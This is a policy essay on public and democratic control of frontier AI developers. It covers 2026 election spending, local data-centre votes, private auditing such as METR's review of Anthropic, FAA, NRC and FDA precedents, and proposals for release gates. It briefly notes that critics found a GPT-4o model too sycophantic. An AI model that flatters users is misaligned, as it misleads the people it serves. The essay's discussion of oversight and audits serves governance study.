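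Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred its gift from being used on elections. By Gage's count, the groups that wanted stricter rules still outspent those that wanted lighter ones, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Wolin's account of corporate money would not lead readers to expect this, although much of the money for stricter rules also came from people who work at AI companies.

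The most expensive fight was the June primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher used his victory speech to reject both companies and promise to regulate them. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that one purpose of the industry's spending is to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. A state legislator considering such a bill may well remember Bores's defeat, but could also notice that supporting AI safety didn't stop Lasher from winning.

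After that primary, the money mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent had gone to competitive general-election races. The most spent on any of these races was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. According to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

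Gage warns against giving the industry's opponents too much credit. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten different candidates, including Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, whom both targeted. Nine were Republicans, and many would have lost anyway in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles. The results still fit poorly with the idea of managed democracy. Wolin thought that managers controlled elections early, through the choice of candidates and issues. The two largest networks did put $50.7 million into the primaries, but they could not keep data centres from becoming an issue or stop candidates from campaigning against their spending.

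### Forty votes against data centres

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and opponents of development won 40 (Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026)). Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters were worried about electricity costs and local control, according to Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) credits Black environmental organisers, whose years of work preceded the votes in some places.

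Candidates for higher office also took up the cause. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas after calling for an end to the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, an exemption that may cost $3.3 billion. Some claims about the issue's effect on the elections were too strong. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records favourable to AI, but this is weak evidence of an effect without the share of Republicans with similar records who kept their seats.

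The ballot measures are still the best evidence against demobilisation, because they let people make a decision, and people did. But the decision was about land, water and electricity. A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another and will probably train the same model there. If enough towns refuse, computing power will cost more and training may slow down, a real but very blunt form of control.

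### Project Blue in Tucson

Wolin's idea of "fugitive democracy" seems to fit these local campaigns. In a 1994 essay of that name, he used "politics" for the endless competition among organised and unequal groups for public resources. He reserved "the political" for the "episodic, rare" moments when people who otherwise differ discover a common concern and use their collective power to protect it. He thought democracy occurred in those moments and doubted that any constitution could preserve it after they had passed.

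In June 2025, the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted 3 to 2 to sell and rezone 290 acres of desert near Tucson for a group of data centres called Project Blue. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, would not name the company that planned to use them, and county officials had signed a non-disclosure agreement. In July, the news site Arizona Luminaria found Amazon's cloud business named in a 2023 county memo.

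Beale wanted water from the city, so it needed Tucson to annex the site. Hundreds of residents came to public meetings that summer. Some worried about the water supply, others about their electricity bills, and many resented the secrecy. On 6 August, the city council voted unanimously against going ahead.

Beale then redesigned the project to use air cooling, which needs far less water, and pursued it on the county land without the city. In December, the state commission that regulates electricity companies approved an agreement to supply the project with power. The commission's members are also elected, but by voters across Arizona.

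Much of this matches Wolin's account. People with different worries found one in common and acted on it, and the organised interest was still there after the crowds went home. But the residents won in August because an elected council had something that Beale needed. Wolin's contrast between democratic moments and settled institutions doesn't account for how much this moment depended on an institution. The moment also had a lasting effect, since the council went on to tighten its rules for large water users. But the residents had no chance to decide which models anyone would train or run at the site, because no council has power over that.

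### Which campaigns changed a decision about a model?

State legislators have acted where Congress has not, but neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act is publicly known to have stopped a release. A campaign over OpenAI's structure came closer to stopping one. OpenAI began as a charity, and in December 2024 it proposed to free its business from the charity's control. Former employees, non-profit groups and academics objected, and many of them petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware, elected officials who supervise charities. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control. That October, the attorneys general accepted terms that gave a safety committee the authority to halt a model's release.

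This changed who can stop a frontier model, and OpenAI had not originally wanted the change. But it does not quite pass the public control test, because the officials in charge shared many of the campaigners' concerns. The committee's members are also directors of OpenAI's charity, and voters cannot replace them.

Lawsuits have changed products more than models. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month, though it may already have been planning them. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books settled for $1.5 billion, and Anthropic kept its models.

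Paying customers have sometimes had quicker results than citizens. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so loudly that the company restored it for subscribers within days. No American election has yet made a developer reverse a decision about a model. But the users succeeded by threatening to take their money elsewhere, and critics thought the model they wanted back was too sycophantic. OpenAI retired it again the following February.

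Employees of AI companies have more bargaining power than customers and know more about the models. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By the autumn, Amodei had called for a slowdown and Anthropic had briefly delayed training its next model. The letter may have contributed to both, but there is no public evidence that it did. But Trump resisted slowing down because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

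Employee power can also work against public oversight. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. The staff had overruled the board of a charity whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity. They may have been right about Altman, but nobody outside the company had a vote on whether he should return.

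By the public control test, Americans have a say over data centres but very little over models. Wolin's claim that citizens withdraw from politics looks wrong in this case. His claim that their actions rarely affect the decisions that matter most to corporate power holds up better, at least until the new Congress has a chance to legislate.

### Should the public decide about technical risk?

Some people would call this lack of influence an advantage. Judging whether a model could help someone make a virus takes training that few voters have, and some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. Public pressure can also make people less safe. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, opposition to nuclear power led the German government to speed up the closure of the country's reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's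 Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that air pollution from the coal plants that replaced much of the lost nuclear power caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year.

This is a strong argument against letting a referendum settle a technical question, but much of what a regulator has to decide isn't technical. Suppose testers estimate that releasing a model carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people, and that the model will certainly save 150 lives through better medicine. The expected loss is 100 lives, fewer than the 150 saved, but a reasonable person could still refuse to run any avoidable risk of a million deaths. The people who might die also may not be the ones the medicine would save or the shareholders who would profit. The testers' skill at estimating the risk gives them no special authority to accept it for everyone else.

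In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that decisions about nuclear strategy always combine technical knowledge with moral judgement, and that experts have no better claim to moral judgement than other citizens. The usual answer is for a legislature to decide how much risk is acceptable and for specialists to measure it. Most Americans seem to want something like this. The 86 per cent who support independent safety standards are asking for a competent body to check the companies rather than asking to run the tests themselves.

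The division is harder to maintain than it sounds, because someone has to choose what the specialists measure. In the AP-NORC poll, adults were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. CAISSI's tests focus on cyberattacks and weapons. That focus may be reasonable, since a government laboratory can measure a model's hacking skill much more easily than its effect on truck drivers. But voters have little chance to question this choice about which dangers count while the testing framework remains secret.

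## Would private auditors reduce the dependence or deepen it?

The most common proposal for checking the companies is to have outside auditors inspect a developer's confidential records and report whether it keeps its promises. Wolin's account gives reason to doubt this remedy, because it would move a public function to another private body. A government that already depends on developers for access to models could come to depend on auditors to understand those models. But auditors could tell officials things that a developer might not volunteer.

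### What the auditors would see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and judge each company's practices against the law, industry standards and its own policies. The auditors would interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, its training, the company's governance records and how the company allocates computing power. They would look at the whole company because a model can do harm inside it even if the model is never released to the public. Their remit would be wider than CAISI's, since it includes social effects such as addiction to AI.

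The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first of four "AI Assurance Levels", which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to soon reach the second, which requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. An audit would have to reach the fourth level to rule out that the company had deceived the auditors about something important, so even a good audit today cannot rule that out.

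The main danger is that a company will hire a lenient auditor. The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. Auditors would choose their own measures of safety, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

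The auditors would need accreditation, which a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke. The government would have the final say on that body's standards. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company.

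None of the paper's 48 authors lists a frontier developer as an employer, but several work for organisations that already test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these would be obvious candidates to do the auditing. The paper presents private auditing partly as a way to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise. That is sensible when the government's own testers have $10 million a year, but it could also make the government's shortage of expertise permanent, because a legislature that sees private auditors doing the job has less reason to fund public ones. Under the proposal, regulators would receive the full audit report only "in some cases", while the company's board and executives would always be able to read it.

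### Licensing private regulators

A more ambitious version would have private bodies write the detailed rules as well as check compliance. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield suggested that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. The proposal came partly from inside a developer. Clark was then OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield advised OpenAI.

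In 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which would have brought a form of this model to California. The attorney general would have designated the private bodies, and developers they certified would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Fathom, a non-profit that backed the bill, calls such bodies "independent verification organisations". The bill stalled in the state senate.

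California's legislators had also tried to require ordinary audits. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year. An earlier version of SB 53 included a similar duty that would have started in 2030, but legislators removed it before the final vote.

Competition between private regulators could push standards down, since a strict one would lose customers. Clark and Hadfield answer that the government can withdraw a licence when the results are bad. This would work for common accidents but not for rare disasters. Suppose a careless regulator's clients cause a catastrophe every 50 years on average, and a careful regulator's clients every 500. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 82 per cent under the careless regulator and 98 per cent under the careful one. After ten such years, the government would have little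 idea which licence to withdraw.

SB 813's protection from lawsuits would also have weakened public control. A lawsuit is one of the few ways an injured person can challenge a developer without first persuading an official to act, and the bill would have let developers use a private certificate as a defense against such suits.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI agents, recently had much of the access that the January proposal describes. Its staff did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company equipment, workspace and access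 to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR's staff. The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. If models help to build their successors, any overseer could have less time to test each one.

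Readers cannot check the conclusion properly. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. Anthropic explained that other developers could use the confidential material to move faster. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing better training methods would speed up the race that worries METR, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. It justifies keeping the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator legally bound to protect it.

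METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table describing the redactions, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The public therefore knows roughly what was redacted, which is more than it knows about the government's testing framework.

Anthropic's control over the scope of the work is more worrying than the redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so even the auditors do not know the answer. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

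### What METR said about the August risk report

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models. In August, it reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although the company considered its central estimate, just under two, more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

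METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR's criticism may have prompted this, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it other reasons to be candid.

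METR had criticised the company before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access to a great deal of internal data. At least with this developer, a critical review did not end the auditor's access.

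METR's funding also makes it less dependent on developers than Wolin might have expected. It is funded by donations, including from the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier developers' employees, but companies give it free use of their models. Some of its donors also have ties to the industry. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund get much of their money from Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, respectively, who both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Still, METR's two reviews do not seem written to please an investor.

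METR compares uncomfortably well with the government's testers. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, seven times CAISI's annual budget, though the money may have to last several years. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, while Meta still had no testing agreement with the US government in May 2026. METR published its findings in November, when the government's testers had yet to resume publishing theirs. It had thus told citizens more than the government's testers had, but any of these developers could refuse to let it back in.

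### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had much stronger legal powers than any AI evaluator, and it still came to rely too heavily on the company it supervised. An airliner needs the FAA's certificate before it can carry passengers. For decades, the agency has let private engineers do part of the checking. It used to appoint engineers who worked for manufacturers but reported to the FAA on certification. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected the engineers, and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually did this work, while the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

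The FAA could keep any part of the work for itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated about a third of the certification plans at first and nearly nine in ten by late 2016. The aircraft's new features included MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development and let it act at lower speeds, but it still relied on a single sensor. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

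An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. It also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the engineers who acted for the FAA. The House transportation committee reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that some of these engineers had known of problems and not told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

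An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary disagreed about the remedy, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that the FAA should improve it, not abandon it. Some evidence supports this view. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and the officials they deceived were doing work the agency had not delegated. Ending delegation would not have stopped that lie, although officials who knew the system better might have caught it.

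Congress, by contrast, had directed the FAA to delegate more fully in a law enacted on 5 October 2018, about three weeks before the first crash. After the inquiries, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each company engineer who acts for it, and those engineers can speak to the agency directly. The law penalises managers who interfere with them and companies that hide safety-critical information. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing's system still left room for retaliation.

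Outside auditors ought to do better than Boeing's engineers, who were company employees. But the FAA's decline is relevant to any audit system. The agency had a veto and a legal right to information from the start, and it gradually lost the knowledge it needed to use them well. This is close to what one would expect from Wolin's argument. Congress reversed the trend only after two crashes, and a serious accident with a frontier model might be much worse.

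### A mandatory test that cannot stop a release

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law that combined public testing with private audits. Khan (2026), writing under the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, comments on it clause by clause. Under the blueprint, the government's testing centre, then still called CAISI, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release once it had enough expertise. Developers would also hire an outside auditor every year. In return, federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

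CAISI could recommend changes under this plan but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes a team four weeks, and the law allows 30 days. If five developers submit models in the same week, the teams will finish two evaluations, and the other three models can be released without being evaluated. A developer expecting an awkward result might choose to submit in a busy month. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could instead trigger a time-limited extension.

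OpenAI's design does avoid giving one government office the power of a censor, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim. The fear of government censorship became more plausible in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The blueprint relies instead on publicity before a release and liability after a disaster, neither of which would do much for the victims of an engineered virus.

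Khan also asks why the annual checks should be private at all. The federal government uses private assessors for cloud services, which are too numerous for officials to inspect themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could probably start sooner than a new profession of certified auditors, would not take fees from the companies they examined, and could use classified information more easily. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private checks might make sense if the number of models grows.

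This is a strong argument on cost and convenience, but it underrates the risk of political interference. In 2026, the White House stopped CAISI from publishing. A private auditor with its own income is harder to silence. Government testing also wouldn't remove developers' influence over the tests, because under the blueprint CAISI would work out its methods with them. Khan accepts that their expertise is necessary but wants the public body to have the final say and publish the methods. Otherwise, a test that developers largely designed would carry the government's authority.

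### Appointment, payment, access and action

Whether private auditing strengthens public authority depends on four things, and each of these arrangements falls short on at least one:

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can see everything | Who can act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's certification unit before the 2020 law | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing, and the FAA if it asks | The FAA, which can refuse a certificate |
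| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by inviting METR | METR's donors | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Annual audits in OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | The developer | Unsettled | CAISI can recommend but not block |

There is good experimental evidence on the first two. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

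A similar scheme for AI would charge developers a fee and let a public body choose the auditor. It might work less well than in Gujarat, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer and a random draw among three would be predictable. Payment also matters less for AI than in accounting. METR took no fee from Anthropic but still needed the company's permission to enter the building. An auditor needs a legal right of access, including to subjects the company would like to drop partway through. Anthropic's October draft bill offered weak protection on both appointment and payment, because it let developers pay evaluators who had certified themselves.

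The full report should go to a public body even when the public gets a shortened one. Khan proposes that developers file unredacted versions of their own safety reports with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions. For METR's assessment, this would have let officials examine the evidence while keeping Anthropic's methods from its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recommends that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. That could work once, but a regulator needs to see every report without having to force its release each time.

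Officials should also make the final decision on whether to block a model. If an auditor could make it, a private body that voters could not remove would be exercising public authority over a company and its customers. If nobody could block a model, the audit would only be advice. The Supreme Court's coal cases allow a private body to do the technical work while a public one decides. But a public body that always accepts the auditor's findings will in time lose the ability to question them, as the FAA did with Boeing. If the government repeated a random fifth of each audit, it would expose careless auditors and have to keep employing people who know how to run the tests.

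## What would make public oversight independent of the developers?

A government that repeats part of each private audit still needs the right to enter the company, money for its testers and the power to act on what they find. Wolin wanted public institutions with that kind of strength and listed some near the end of *Democracy Incorporated*.

### Wolin's remedies

Wolin's list of reforms, which Johnson quotes in full, includes rolling back the American empire and the practices of managed democracy, strengthening environmental protection, reviving populist politics, and undoing tax rules that favour the rich. The items that matter most for AI are independent regulatory agencies, trustworthy scientific advice, and courts and legislatures that check the executive.

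Wolin also wanted citizens to rebuild democracy from below. According to Anschuetz's *Why Obama Is Necessarily Disappointing Us* (OpEdNews, 2011), they would start with local politics and with decisions inside ordinary institutions, where their presence would "chasten the actions of those entrusted with power". They would also encourage a counter-elite of public servants in national government. Both ideas apply to AI oversight, since a town council can refuse water to a data centre, but only a national body is likely to have the staff and legal power to examine a model.

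Johnson admired Wolin's book but called its list of remedies "more a guide to what has gone wrong" than a plan for fixing it. Wolin had described a political system in which corporations donate heavily, and Johnson doubted that parties funded this way would enact the remedies. The Trump administration has done little to ease that doubt. In September 2026, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

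Johnson may be too doubtful about political will, since California, New York and the EU have all passed laws on frontier AI despite heavy lobbying. But he was right that the list contains no mechanisms. The five tests can supply some, because each describes something a government or its citizens must be able to do.

### A right of access, and inspectors on site

To pass the knowledge test, a government needs a law that lets its testers obtain a model, the developer's logs of how it behaved, and reports of serious incidents, whether or not the developer agrees. This right should begin when the company starts using the model internally, because some of the riskiest work happens before release.

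Legislators would have to decide which models to cover. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that computing power is easy to measure and known before training starts, but a developer can stay under a computing threshold or add abilities afterwards with little extra computing. It recommends using any threshold only as a screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports and authority to update the criteria. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that companies also notify the government before large training runs and that auditors receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. These measures would make it harder to train a frontier model in secret.

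The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and keeps two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. Federal rules give them the same access as regular employees and forbid the owner to announce that an inspector has arrived. Under NRC guidance, they should spend at least 50 hours a year at each site during late nights, weekends and holidays.

An inspector who works beside the same people for years may become reluctant to criticise them, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits how long inspectors stay at one site. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) raised that limit from seven years to ten because the agency was struggling to fill the posts.

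Inspectors based at a plant can still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years while Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors were stationed there. The agency's inspector general later found that NRC managers had let the plant postpone an inspection shutdown largely to spare its owner the cost.

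More recently, the NRC has been reducing its inspections. In February 2026, its staff proposed changes that could cut annual direct inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The commissioners also decided that by 2028 plant owners will lead the mock terrorist attacks that test their guards, while the NRC watches. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that the agency first reviewed trends in the plants' performance, so a good safety record may justify some of the cuts. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) links the change in security drills to the Trump administration's growing interference in the agency.

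The nuclear case suggests that inspectors who work close to the operators they oversee learn things they could not learn from documents, and that rotating inspectors is a reasonable precaution against friendships with those operators, but neither practice protects inspectors from pressure from their own superiors.

A similar scheme for AI could place two inspectors at each of the five developers that had testing agreements in May 2026. At an assumed $400,000 a year each, including overheads, the ten inspectors would cost $4 million a year, less than half of CAISI's budget. They would need a larger team of testers to support them, because a developer can change its models much faster than a power company can change a reactor.

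The main objection to giving testers access to models is the risk of theft, since every extra person with access and every extra copy of a model gives a spy another way in. Testers could reduce the risk by working on the developer's own machines, but then the developer could watch them. The law should let them use a secure government site when they need to work unobserved.

### Drug companies pay for their own reviewers

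Public testers also need computers and competitive pay, and CAISSI's $10 million will not buy much of either. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar shortage until 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies for reviewing their products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), fees covered 7 per cent of the drug-review programme's cost in 1993 and 75 per cent in 2023. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* lists $1.36 billion in spending from fees and $399 million from appropriations, so the industry paid about 77 per cent. The money supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff.

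The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a 2026 fee of $4,682,003 for an application with clinical data and an annual fee of $442,213 for an approved product. These fees are large, but a company cannot use them to buy a particular decision. It owes the application fee when it applies, and the FDA pools the money. A formula sets the total the agency aims to collect, so approving more drugs does not bring the agency more money.

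The arrangement has made reviews much faster. BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies, credits it with largely ending the "drug lag", the delay before new medicines reached American patients. American Action Forum's *Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* also finds that decisions became faster and more consistent, but mentions the risk that deadlines could cut deliberation short. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed their data.

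The companies have more influence over the deadlines than over individual decisions. Every five years, they negotiate the FDA's performance goals with the agency, and Congress has generally accepted the terms unchanged. If Congress does not renew the current law by 30 September 2027, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees, so legislators have a strong reason to pass whatever the agency and the industry propose.

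An AI fee should pool developers' payments, as FDA fees do, but developers should not negotiate its terms. Congress could make the fee permanent, as it has done with many other FDA fees, and set the amount by formula. It could also require a minimum of public funding, as it does for drug review, so that fees add to the agency's budget rather than replace it. If five developers shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold would keep the fee from becoming the barrier to start-ups that Stigler would expect.

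Paying government testers more would require a separate law. Congress has already let the FDA pay some scientists up to the president's salary of $400,000. Leading AI researchers can earn far more, but a tester who would refuse a 90% pay cut might accept a 50% cut to do interesting public work.

### A power to delay a release

The veto test requires the power to delay a dangerous model, which Belfield describes as "release gate regulation". An agency might have 30 days to test a model and could then order one further 30-day delay, with written reasons. The developer could challenge that order immediately, and the agency would have to persuade a court to extend the delay any further. Under Anthropic's October draft bill, the agency would have had to go to court first.

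Khan found that OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model if the testers missed their deadline, and the law must also avoid this gap. The testing period should therefore begin when the testers have working access, and pause if the developer withholds something they need. A court should be able to end a pause, because an agency that could pause testing whenever it was short of staff would effectively have no deadline.

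Developers would bear most of the burden. The White House shortened its voluntary review from 90 days to 30, and *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* points out that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. There is also a free-speech objection, because American courts are suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to publish.

A delay may also achieve little if a similar model is available from abroad. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying the administration's framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese families of open models. One answer is to delay a model only for the danger it adds. If a model that anyone can already download produces the same attack, testers have a problem to report to the software's maker, but a weak reason to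 delay the new model.

A written rule would also protect developers, because a company could take a written order to a judge and ask why officials set the limits where they did and whether they would change them again. CyberScoop found both unclear when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic in June.

### Who met whom, and who can leave

For the authorship test, a government should publish each draft of a rule and a record of its meetings with developers. The FDA does some of this. Its published minutes of a 2 April negotiation (FDA, 2026) list seven FDA officials and six industry representatives, including people from Eli Lilly, Bayer and Vertex. A journalist could use records like these, together with successive drafts, to check which changes a company had asked for.

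Publishing records is easy but has little effect by itself. Congress has kept accepting the drug-fee agreements even though outsiders can see who negotiated them. Officials may also say less in recorded meetings and more by telephone. They cannot publish every detail of a classified test, so a legislative committee would have to read the details they withhold.

Limits on moving between firms and regulators have a bigger drawback, because they discourage recruits. A sensible rule would let a developer's engineers join the testing agency but keep them off cases involving their old employer for two years. Officials who decide on releases could be required to wait a year, on full pay, before joining a developer. Stricter rules for junior testers would probably do more harm than good, since an agency that can't recruit from the industry would end up asking it for advice.

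### A second supplier, and a modest public laboratory

Agencies could improve their chances on the exit test without building their own model by keeping a second supplier's model ready for important tasks and practising the switch once a year. They would then know their dependencies before an emergency, unlike the health department when it dropped Claude. This would need a second contract and some duplicated engineering. One objection is that the government would still depend on the industry, even with two suppliers.

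Belfield explored a much bigger step, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models with companies in a public-private partnership. He thought this could be more legitimate and secure than projects led by Big Tech or a single state. But he expected frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars. The arrangement would also join the state and the firms more closely than any present contract does, which might solve the problem of exit by leaving no one outside the partnership.

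A public laboratory that specialises in testing seems a better investment. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department that would develop ways of measuring models and identify security risks. As a federally funded research centre, it could recruit more competitively than an ordinary government office. The government would still rent its most capable models from developers, but it would not have to rely on them to evaluate those models.

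### Findings that citizens can use

Public control depends first on publication. Within a month of each release, the testing agency should have to publish which dangers it examined, what it found and whether the developer fixed the problem. Details too dangerous to publish would go to a bipartisan congressional committee. The agency would need staff to decide which details to withhold, and it would sometimes get this wrong, perhaps by publishing a clue that helps an attacker or, more often, by hiding something embarrassing.

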